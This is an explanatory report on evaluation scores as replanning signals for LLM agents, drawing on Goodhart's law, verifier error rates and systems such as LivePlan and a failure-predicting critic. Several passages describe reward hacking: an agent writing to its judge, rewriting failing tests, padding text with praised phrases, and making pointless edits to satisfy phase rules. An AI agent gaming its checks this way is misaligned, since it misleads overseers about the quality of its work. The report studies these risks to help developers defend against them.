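# Evaluation metrics as replanning signals in LLM agents, and how the signals are gamed

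## How an evaluation score comes to steer an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model to work through a task in steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, and software carries it out through a tool such as a search engine, a code editor or a robot arm. The software then adds the result to the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next action. The full record of actions and results on one task is called a trajectory, and the part up to a given step is called a prefix. Trajectories can run to hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones, so many developers evaluate agents during a task as well as at the end.

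An evaluation score given after a task is finished describes the agent, and an error in it misleads whoever reads it. When a score arrives during the task and makes the agent drop its plan, it acts as a control signal, so an error leads the agent to take the wrong action.

### The loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent for a one-page summary of the company's parental leave policy. The agent plans to find the policy, read it and draft the summary. It searches the company's documents and finds two versions, dated 2023 and 2025, but opens the older one by mistake and writes a draft from it. An evaluator, which is whatever produces the score, then rates the draft. Here the evaluator is a second LLM instructed to grade summaries from 0 to 10. A few lines of ordinary code compare the rating with a threshold, say 7. If the rating is 8, the agent delivers the summary. If it is 5, the code sends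 the grader's critique back to the agent, which revises its plan, opens the 2025 version and drafts again. The loop runs until a draft passes or the retries run out.

AWS's *Evaluator reflect-refine loop patterns*, guidance for developers from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of an evaluator that checks a policy summary for coverage, tone and legal correctness. If the rating falls below a threshold, the developer's code calls the generator again with the critique in its prompt, or passes the feedback to a separate refining agent, and repeats until the response is acceptable. AWS bases the pattern on control theory and compares it to an older loop in software deployment, in which a failed test on a new build triggers a rollback, a patch or a retry.

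Other companies sell the loop ready-made. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop in which the developer writes a rubric and a grader with a separate context scores the work against it. A verdict of "needs revision" starts another round, with a limit of three rounds by default and twenty at most. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) apply this loop to a research brief, with a grader that fetches every link and checks every quotation. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents a similar component for a widely used agent library.

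An agent's work can also be held to thresholds on several scores at once. An engineer at Anthropic built a system for writing web applications in which the evaluator clicked through the running program and graded it on several criteria, each with a hard threshold. If the program missed any threshold, that stage of the work failed and the generator received detailed feedback. In an earlier experiment on web design, the generator's prompt also included the criteria, so they influenced the designs before the evaluator had scored anything. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the designs toward one particular look. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

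AWS's *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns that noisy feedback can make an agent worse if it changes the agent's behaviour at runtime. This is in slight tension with AWS's own reflect-refine loop. The warning is mainly about automatic changes to prompts and configuration, which affect every later user, whereas the loop changes one draft, but the feedback is equally noisy in both cases.

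### Where the scores come from, and what they set off

The easiest score to obtain is an error from the environment. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (early 2026) describes a method that replans when an action fails unexpectedly, or when an observation contradicts a condition that the rest of the plan needs. The method also uses the model's confidence as a signal. Confidence needs calibration before it can be compared with a threshold, which means that about 80% of the claims to which the model gives 80% confidence should turn out true. The method therefore adjusts the raw confidence using tasks that its developers set aside for calibration.

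Progress rules check whether an agent is stuck. *RePlan-Bot* (2026), a system for agents that follow household-style instructions in a physical or simulated scene, sends the list of sub-goals back for review when one of them takes too many steps. *PreFlect* (2026) lets the agent replan when progress stalls or the plan is no longer feasible. A critic is an evaluator, often a small trained model, that predicts from the prefix whether the trajectory will fail. A judge is an LLM prompted to grade an output or a trajectory, like the grader of the leave summary. Software tests run the agent's code and report whether it passes.

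These scores differ in how closely they measure what the user wants and in how much the agent's wording can change them. Rephrasing can't change a "file not found" error, but the error doesn't show whether the summary is legally correct. A judge can assess legal correctness to some extent, but it reads prose, so good writing can earn the summary a higher score than its content deserves.

How often to score the agent is a separate choice. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared several replanning triggers for agents that cooperate with a partner. Replanning every ten steps, after certain events, or whenever an LLM judge called for it produced tens to more than a hundred replans per episode. A trigger that fired only on contradicting evidence usually produced a handful, with comparable reward. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned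 Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced a robot agent's model check every five steps with a progress trigger, which cut model calls from 109.5 per episode to about two for one robot model. Of the episodes in which this agent replanned, 47.1% succeeded. That figure alone doesn't show that replanning helped, because some of those episodes might have succeeded without it.

An intervention is anything the system does other than let the agent continue. The mildest is adding a warning to the agent's context. The system can also retry a step, roll back to an earlier state, discard the plan, hand the task to a person or a stronger model, or stop. An intervention on a trajectory that would have succeeded anyway is a false alarm. A stricter threshold catches more failures but usually causes more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with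 a false alarm.

### Goodhart's law

Every score in the loop is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the economist Charles Goodhart's wording, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the first reference to the law as a paper on British monetary management that Goodhart presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975.

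Goodhart later wrote, in an account reprinted in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each central bank trying to control inflation tended to target the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures that the banks had picked. He meant the line as a humorous aside. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of the period from which the data come.

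That last point also applies to agents. A judge whose ratings matched human ratings on last month's drafts may have been a good judge then, but no agent was yet revising its drafts until the judge approved. The more familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's own wording suits this subject better because it is about control.

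Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend" to collapse when it is used for control, not that it always will. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards with increasing pressure in small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so the effect was common but far from universal.

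Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only measure a metric M, so the regulator picks a threshold c and admits whatever has M ≥ c. The developer who sets a pass mark of 7 for leave summaries is in the same position.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest case. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high M favors lucky drafts as well as good ones. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a draft that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest variant to correct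 for, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. I think both are right in different senses, because a developer can correct the winning score, but applying the same correction to every draft doesn't change which one ranks first.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for high scores leads to outputs for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the developer checked the judge against human readers on first drafts. After a dozen rounds of critiques about coverage, the summary has a qualifying clause for every exception in the policy. No first draft looked like that, and nobody has checked whether the judge and the readers still agree on such summaries. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the relationship can change abruptly.

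*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Summaries with many citations may be better on average because careful reading produces both the citations and the quality. If the feedback demands more citations, the agent adds them without reading more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scorers, makes the same point about answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting for length does not make an answer informative.

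*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. An agent might address a sentence in the summary to the judge, or edit a test that its code keeps failing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect to capture this variant because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists judge manipulation and test rewriting among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

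### Three different failures

The four mechanisms explain how a score can diverge from the goal. An agent in a loop can also respond wrongly to an accurate score. For example, a judge may correctly rate a half-finished draft as poor, but an agent that then discards its plan may have too little budget left to do better. A later case in this report involves a critic that predicted failures accurately but whose interventions still lowered success.

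*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a case study of models that edit drawings written as code, recommends measuring separately whether a verifier accepts and rejects correctly and whether its guidance improves the work. The same verifier helped some generators and hindered others. Revision can also damage work that was fine. In *FormalRx* (2026), a study of translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the first round of revisions with one evaluator repaired nothing and left five fewer statements passing, because noise in the evaluator sent correct translations back for repair.

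A second possibility requires no misconduct, so an auditor who checks the trajectory for cheating will find none. An agent that has no information about the judge and writes each plan from scratch will still deliver too many plans that the judge overrates, because those plans are among the ones that pass.

Finally, the agent may try to raise the score directly, for example by padding the summary with phrases that earlier critiques praised or by changing the test. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy without achieving the goal behind it, or while harming that goal. It is called in-context reward hacking when it arises during use, through feedback in the model's context and with no change to the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) names two conditions that invite it under strong optimisation: the system can learn the signal, and satisfying the signal is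 easier than doing the task. The paper proposes keeping the judge as one input and letting fixed, mechanical checks overrule it.

The right fix depends on the failure. A better judge won't help an agent that replans at the wrong moment, and locking the test files won't stop a judge from passing weak plans by accident.

### Replanning until a plan passes

Accidental gaming is easy to underestimate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are good, and a judge passes 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The agent replans until a plan passes, and each attempt is independent.

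Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are good, and 90 of these pass the evaluation. Of the 900 bad plans, 180 also pass, so only one in three of the 270 passing plans is good. The log records a pass for every plan the agent accepted, including the bad ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) states this in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by the judge's pass rate for good plans divided by its pass rate for bad ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 gives 1 to 2.

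More attempts do not help with this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that the false positives of a verifier cap the accuracy of resampling, whatever the computing budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is good and passes (0.09 here), and s the chance that it passes at all (0.27). With at most N attempts, the chance of ending with a good plan is

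(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it climbs to 1. The first factor is the ceiling, one in three.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a good plan | Accepts a bad plan | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| No limit | 33% | 67% | 0% |

When extra attempts produce a plan where the agent would otherwise have had none, the plan is bad two times out of three. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good, this agent would do better to report that it has no plan. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts is often below ten once false positives carry a penalty.

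The judge still raises the share of good plans from one in ten to one in three. A developer who removed it because it is imperfect would be worse off, but it would be a mistake to treat a pass as proof that a plan is good.

For comparison with the assumed rates, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If 10% of plans are good, as before, about 22% of the plans accepted at those rates would be good. A stricter scorer in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It would raise the share of good plans to 77%, but would need about thirteen attempts per accepted plan, against fewer than three for the lenient verifier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that in a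 loop that retries until something passes, rejecting correct answers reduces throughput but not precision. These error rates are only a rough guide to plans, because they were measured on mathematics answers and, for the strict scorer, on artificially corrupted ones.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example, because some tasks are too hard for the agent. Suppose that 20% of its plans are good on half of the tasks, and none are good on the other half. The average is still 10%, but only about 26% of accepted plans are now good, because the agent keeps replanning on the impossible tasks until a bad plan passes. The effect of uneven difficulty can be large. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them, but the measured figure was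 61%. Adding judges does not easily solve the problem either, since a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges.

The judge described so far returns only a verdict, but in real loops it also returns a critique, and the planner adapts to it. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) points out that a generator that adapts to past verdicts can find the verifier's weak spots, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when the loop keeps using it.

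Suppose the planner learns from the feedback to write bad plans that pass 60% of the time, and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 plans, 90 good ones and 540 bad ones now pass, so about 14% of accepted plans are good. Yet a dashboard would show the agent improving, because the pass rate has risen from 27% to 63% and the average number of attempts has dropped from 3.7 to 1.6.

Feedback can also improve the plans, which is usually its purpose. But in this example, the share of good plans would have to rise from 10% to 25% just to bring their share among accepted plans back to one in three. Even without that improvement, the judge is still of some use, because 14% of accepted plans are good, compared with 10% of all plans. It becomes useless only when bad plans pass as often as good ones, at 90%, and then nearly every plan passes on the first attempt.

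## Replanning when an agent stops making progress

The simplest replanning triggers count steps, because good writing can raise a judge's rating but can't change how many steps an agent has taken. If an agent has spent too long on one kind of work, the system treats it as stuck and intervenes. This rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same trajectory. However, it can wrongly flag an agent that has spent a long time on one kind of work because the task is hard.

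### How LivePlan watches a programming agent

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that monitors an agent while it fixes bugs in large software projects. The agent is SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets an LLM read, edit and run code. LivePlan sorts the agent's actions into four phases: navigation (looking for the faulty code), reproduction (making the bug occur), patching (editing the code) and validation (testing the edit).

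Before each action runs, LivePlan checks the agent's trajectory against ten rules, without using an LLM. Four rules detect stagnation. Each covers one phase and fires when the agent stays in that phase for more than seven steps in a row. A fifth fires when the agent repeats an action, such as reopening a file. The other five cover more serious problems: patching before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting without validation, looping in reasoning, and looping in actions.

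When one of the five serious rules fires, LivePlan blocks the proposed action and adds advice to the agent's context. It blocks at most five times in a row and then lets the action through, because an agent that kept ignoring the advice would otherwise be stuck. For stagnation, LivePlan lets the action run and shows the agent a message afterwards. For long navigation, the stock message lists three options: keep exploring but only in relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, or start editing if there is already enough information.

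Because the stock messages are generic, LivePlan can also call a second, stronger LLM for advice about the particular bug. This advisor receives the bug report, the recent steps, the previous advice and the stock message, and recommends only the next step. LivePlan waits at least five steps between calls. This is a mild form of replanning, since the agent decides how much of its plan to change.

Liu and colleagues keep the advisor out of the decision to intervene because, they argue, an LLM that has to give corrective advice tends to find a problem whether or not there is one. In one of their examples, an advisor reviewed the trajectory every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code that contained the bug, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it yet and recommended more exploration. The advisor suggested a patch only after step 15, when the agent had already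 decided to end the run.

### What two averages say about false alarms

To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified agent and recorded the most consecutive steps it spent in one phase in each run. This averaged 5.64 steps in runs that fixed the bug and 7.61 in runs that didn't. They set the threshold at seven, between the two averages.

The averages show that failed runs tend to contain longer stays. But the false alarm rate depends on how many successful runs contain a stay of more than seven steps, which the averages don't show. The table gives three invented sets of runs, all with averages of 5.64 and 7.61.

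| How the longest stays vary | Alarm in successful runs | Alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is within one step of its group's average | 0% | 61% |
| The agent is equally likely to leave the phase at every step | 26% | 37% |
| 80% of runs have short stays (3 steps if successful, 5 if failed), and the rest have very long ones (about 16 and 18) | 20% | 20% |

The threshold works very well in the first set but is useless in the last, because an alarm there is equally likely in a run that will succeed and in one that will fail.

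LivePlan's results suggest that false alarms are common for at least one model. Without help, MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models Liu and colleagues tested as agents, solved 74.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs. With LivePlan, the alarm for long validation went off in 47.8% of tasks. These percentages add up to 122%, so in at least 22% of all tasks, the alarm went off even though the model had solved the task without help. Results vary from run to run, so some of these alarms may have been justified, but it seems unlikely that most were.

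The averages also don't show whether a long stay causes failure. A difficult bug can require a long search and also be hard to fix, in which case cutting the search short won't help. In one task, LivePlan flagged long navigation at step 14, and the advisor correctly named all five parts of the fix. The agent started editing, later undid one of the correct edits, and submitted an incomplete patch. The unmodified agent kept reading until step 24 and then fixed the bug.

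I think a rough threshold is defensible here because stagnation only triggers a stock message, and one of the options it offers is to carry on. The threshold would be much harder to defend if the alarm discarded the plan or stopped the run. Some statistical methods guarantee a false alarm rate, but they need the scores of individual runs, not just two averages.

### Did the interventions help?

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of bugs. They compared it with SAGE, an earlier method in which an advisor reads a finished run, writes a new plan and has the agent start again. They also tested two reduced versions of LivePlan. One used only the stock messages, and the other called the advisor every five steps instead of waiting for a rule to fire. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

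| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| SAGE | 18.8 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
| Stock messages only | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
| Advisor every five steps | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| LivePlan | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

LivePlan raised the success rates of the same three models on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 percentage points. The average extra cost was about $0.08 per task.

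Much of the gain for the two weaker models seems to come from a stronger LLM's advice, since they also improved a lot with an advisor on a fixed schedule. Calling the advisor only when a rule fired added another two to five points. LivePlan still called the advisor at least once in 83% to 94% of runs, so it was selective mainly in how often it intervened within a run. For MiniMax-M2.5, it averaged 1.5 interventions per run, compared with 7.4 on the fixed schedule.

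Across the three models, the agent with LivePlan solved 92 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the unmodified agent failed, and failed 11 that the unmodified agent solved. With the advisor on a fixed schedule, those numbers were 99 and 44. Chance could account for the 44 failures, though Liu and colleagues largely blame bad advice. When they ran the unmodified agent twice, between 12% and 20% of tasks changed outcome. If one of those two runs is the one in the table, the published success rates imply that about 44 of the tasks it solved failed in the other run, with no advice at all. LivePlan's 11 is well below that, which suggests that its interventions made the agent more consistent.

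Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only tasks where both unmodified runs had the same outcome. LivePlan still came first for every model, but its gains shrank by more than a third, to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. Some shrinkage is expected, because tasks that the agent solves only some of the time are the easiest to rescue.

The experiments did not switch off individual rules, so they don't show how much the seven-step rule contributed. The rules against going in circles fired in 95.5% of DeepSeek-V3's SWE-bench Pro tasks, and those against skipping a phase fired in 80.7%. Long navigation, the most common kind of stagnation for that model, set off an alarm in only 26.1% of tasks. The blocking rules may therefore account for most of the model's improvement.

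The phase rules would also be easy to game. A pointless edit resets the navigation count, and a trivial test can count as validation. Liu and colleagues report no agent doing this on purpose, and the benchmark's measure of success doesn't depend on the phases. However, they suggest training future agents with rewards for following the advice. Agents would then have a reason to look compliant by making pointless edits, which are easier than correct ones.

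### Triggers that respond to evidence or risk

A step count doesn't reflect what the agent has learned. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, discussed in the previous section, instead has its agent replan when its partner in a cooperative cooking game does something unexpected. The agent maintains probabilities for what the partner is doing, such as chopping or washing up. Before updating them, it checks how likely the partner's latest actions would be if its best guess were right. If that likelihood falls below a threshold, the agent treats the actions as contradicting its guess and replans.

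The agent replans after a contradiction only if it was confident in its guess, the guess had stayed the same over several updates, the agent is in the middle of a task, and some time has passed since the last replan. These conditions keep a single odd movement by the partner from disrupting the agent's work.

In one kitchen layout with one group of partners, this trigger earned an average reward of 1,533 with 2 replans per episode. Replanning every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 replans, and replanning whenever an LLM judge recommended it earned 1,480 with 119. But with another group of partners in the same layout, the trigger earned 337, compared with 515 for replanning every ten steps and 403 for the judge. Across all nine combinations of layout and partners, it beat the fixed schedule in seven and the judge in six, often by small margins.

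A comparison with an agent that lacked this trigger shows why timing matters. In the first layout, both agents identified the partner's activity about equally well, with 79% and 78% accuracy. The agent without the trigger chose or continued an unsuitable task 41% of the time when it had identified the activity correctly, compared with 20% for the agent with the trigger.

Thresholds can also depend on how much damage an action could do. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses failed customer-service runs, adds guidance to the agent's context and supervises the next attempt. One of its checks measures how far the agent's current action departs in meaning from the task and the guidance. The system considers intervening at a score of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. Intervening earlier on destructive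 actions makes sense because closing the wrong bank account may be irreversible, while an unnecessary search wastes only a little time. For high-risk actions, a second LLM has to confirm the problem before the system intervenes.

AgentTether also averages the score over recent steps, giving the latest step a weight of 0.3. If the average is 0.30 and one exploratory action scores 0.90, the new average is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48, just below the default threshold. A second such action would push the average above the threshold.

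Supervising the second attempt seems worthwhile because agents soon stop following the initial guidance. Without supervision, 99% of reruns followed the guidance immediately after receiving it, but only 71% still did at the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth. On 83 banking tasks that the agent had initially failed, it solved 13 with supervision that it had not solved with guidance alone, and failed 3 that it had solved with guidance alone. On 14 airline tasks, supervision led to two additional successes and two additional failures. Zhao and colleagues switched the whole supervision layer on or off in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the separate thresholds were well chosen.

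An agent can also replan only after part of its plan has failed. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents that replanned once if an LLM judge found that repeated attempts had not achieved a subgoal. Success rose substantially, although the new plans matched human plans less closely than the original ones had. The agents had explored the websites by then, and a plan that suits the actual pages need not look like one a person would write. However, an LLM also judged the final success, so part of the gain could be due to errors in its judgments.

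### Tuning a threshold on 18 games

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, illustrate how easily a small test can mislead someone choosing a threshold. Their agent plays a version of Battleship in which it can ask questions about where the ships are, and some of the information it receives is wrong. The program computes its confidence from how well its recent predictions matched what happened. It can ask an LLM to revise its strategy only if confidence has stayed below a threshold for at least two turns, three turns have passed since the last revision, and a simulated preview shows an improvement.

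A threshold of 0 turns these revisions off, and a threshold of 1 allows them whenever the other conditions permit, which was on 4% to 5% of turns. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increased the win rate from 50.0% to 61.1% in a test of 18 games, but reduced it from 57.4% to 53.7% in a test of 54 games.

The gain was from 9 wins to 11 and the loss was from 31 wins to 29, so each percentage change reflects a difference of only two games. With 11 wins out of 18, a 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 39% to 80%. A developer would need roughly 320 games at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 11 points, and almost 1,600 to detect a gain of five points. Playing the same boards at both settings can reduce the number of games needed, but 18 would still be far too few.

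Trying several thresholds makes the problem worse. Jung and Son tried four on the 18 games, and three produced a win rate of exactly 50.0%. A developer would naturally have picked the fourth. But the best setting in a small test is likely to have benefited from chance, which is the regressional Goodhart effect from the previous section applied to the threshold. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of tasks and check it on another. The larger test was also inconclusive, because it can't distinguish a small loss from a small gain.

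The choice of metric matters too. The agent's aiming-accuracy score rose in both tests, but its win rate rose in one and fell in the other. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would have kept even the revisions that lowered the win rate.

Jung and Son also tested a version in which fixed rules, rather than an LLM, made the revisions. On average, these revisions had almost no effect on accuracy, but on individual boards the effect ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. The revisions helped when the agent was uncertain for several turns. They hurt when its confidence dipped briefly and would have recovered by itself, because they drew shots away from an area the agent was already targeting correctly.

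### Why replanning too often can hurt

Replanning can set an agent back even when the new plan is as good as the old one. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit five steps away in each direction. If it picks one exit and sticks with it, it gets out in five steps. If it picks again at random before every step, it takes 25 steps on average, because each switch undoes the previous step.

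Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Learning When to Plan*. They had Llama-3.3-70B agents play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search for a target in a graph that they could only partly see. Some agents never planned, while others planned at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. In both environments, the agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step also turned back most often, as the corridor example would suggest. Frequent planning may also have hurt performance by lengthening the context, since each plan adds text for the model to read.

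In their framework, an agent should replan only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The cost includes computation, delay and instability, and they write the last of these as

instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. Frequent replanning does little harm if the plans are nearly perfect, but becomes expensive if they are poor. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and Paglieri and colleagues did not fit it to data. It also leaves out the corridor case, in which good plans conflict with each other.

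In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off by simulating agents in a grid world where targets appeared and disappeared. They varied how many steps of a plan an agent took before reconsidering it, and how fast the world changed. Agents that stuck to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, because the others spent too much time deliberating. But in a fast-changing world, reconsidering often could work better, because agents noticed sooner that a target had gone. Agents could also do well by keeping to a plan until a relevant event occurred, such as the disappearance of the target.

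This helps explain why no single interval suits every agent. The code in a repository usually stays the same while a programming agent reads it, so the agent's plan becomes outdated mainly because of what the agent itself discovers or changes. In the cooking game, the partner can make a plan outdated at any moment. Frequent replanning did not clearly lower rewards in that game, even at more than a hundred replans per episode, so in some settings its main drawback may be the extra computation.

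Paglieri and colleagues found that models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. Training worked better. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of play that mixed steps with and without a new plan, then trained it further with rewards for progress in Crafter. It scored 0.387, slightly above the 0.379 of the 70-billion-parameter model without this training, and produced 85% less text. Developers who can't retrain the agent can train a separate critic to predict when it is about to fail.

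## An accurate failure predictor that made agents worse

In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that predicted failures accurately, but interrupting agents based on its predictions usually lowered their success rates. In the worst case, an agent's success rate fell from 46.7% to 12.2%.

### The critic and its interventions

The critic is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failed trajectory a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The critic reached 0.936 on tasks outside its training data. A version with 14 billion parameters did no better, scoring between 0.752 and 0.927 in four training configurations.

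When the estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either rolled the agent back to an earlier state or warned it of the predicted failure and prompted it to reconsider. The system could intervene at most three times per task.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three models as agents in the same open-source agent library. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article), GAIA (30 harder research tasks that call for tools) and ALFWorld (202 household chores simulated in text). They ran each task three times, and tested each intervention both with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

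| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
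| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | – | – |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, the critic lowered success in 23 of 24 comparisons and made no difference in the other. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 to 29 points on HotPotQA and 30 to 34 on GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents rarely succeeded, success rose slightly in every comparison in the table.

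Some of the results are much stronger than others. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax-M2.1's losses far exceed those thresholds, but most of the other differences do not. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, with a p-value of 0.014, apparently uncorrected for the number of settings tested. With four settings, the correction that Vasudev and colleagues use would require a p-value below 0.0125, so the gain would narrowly miss significance.

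### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues call it a recovery when an intervention rescues a run that would have failed, and a disruption when it spoils a run that would have succeeded. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. Each task then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it fails without the critic and whether the intervention changes that outcome.

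| | Succeeds with the critic | Fails with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | p × r (recovery) | p × (1 − r) |
| Succeeds without the critic | (1 − p) × (1 − d) | (1 − p) × d (disruption) |

Only recoveries and disruptions alter the success rate, so

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r exceeds (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

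p > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. Intervening rescues more runs than it ruins only when the agent fails more often than this.

Vasudev and colleagues tried the formula in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, which gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Out of 1,000 such tasks, 890 would fail without the critic. Its interventions would rescue about 107 of those and spoil about 62 of the 110 successes, for a net gain of 45 tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. The critic helps here because there are so few successes to spoil. If the agent failed on half of the tasks and r and d stayed the same, the critic would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

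In the separate run on all 202 ALFWorld tasks, performance improved as predicted, but not by the predicted amount. The best setting gained 2.8 points, and the others gained between 0.3 and 2.1.

When p, r and d all come from the same runs, the formula necessarily reproduces the observed change. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, for example, interventions disrupted 11 of Qwen-3-8B's 58 successes and recovered 7 of its 42 failures, so its success rate fell by four percentage points. The formula makes a prediction only when a developer measures r and d on one set of tasks and assumes they hold on another.

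### Why good predictions didn't help

AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold, so a critic can rank trajectories almost perfectly while scoring nearly all of them above 0.6. Something like this seems to have happened in the same set of 100 HotPotQA tasks. Qwen-3-8B received three interventions, the maximum, on 78 of them, although it would have failed only 42 without the critic. The critic therefore intervened three times on at least 36 of the 58 tasks that the model would have solved.

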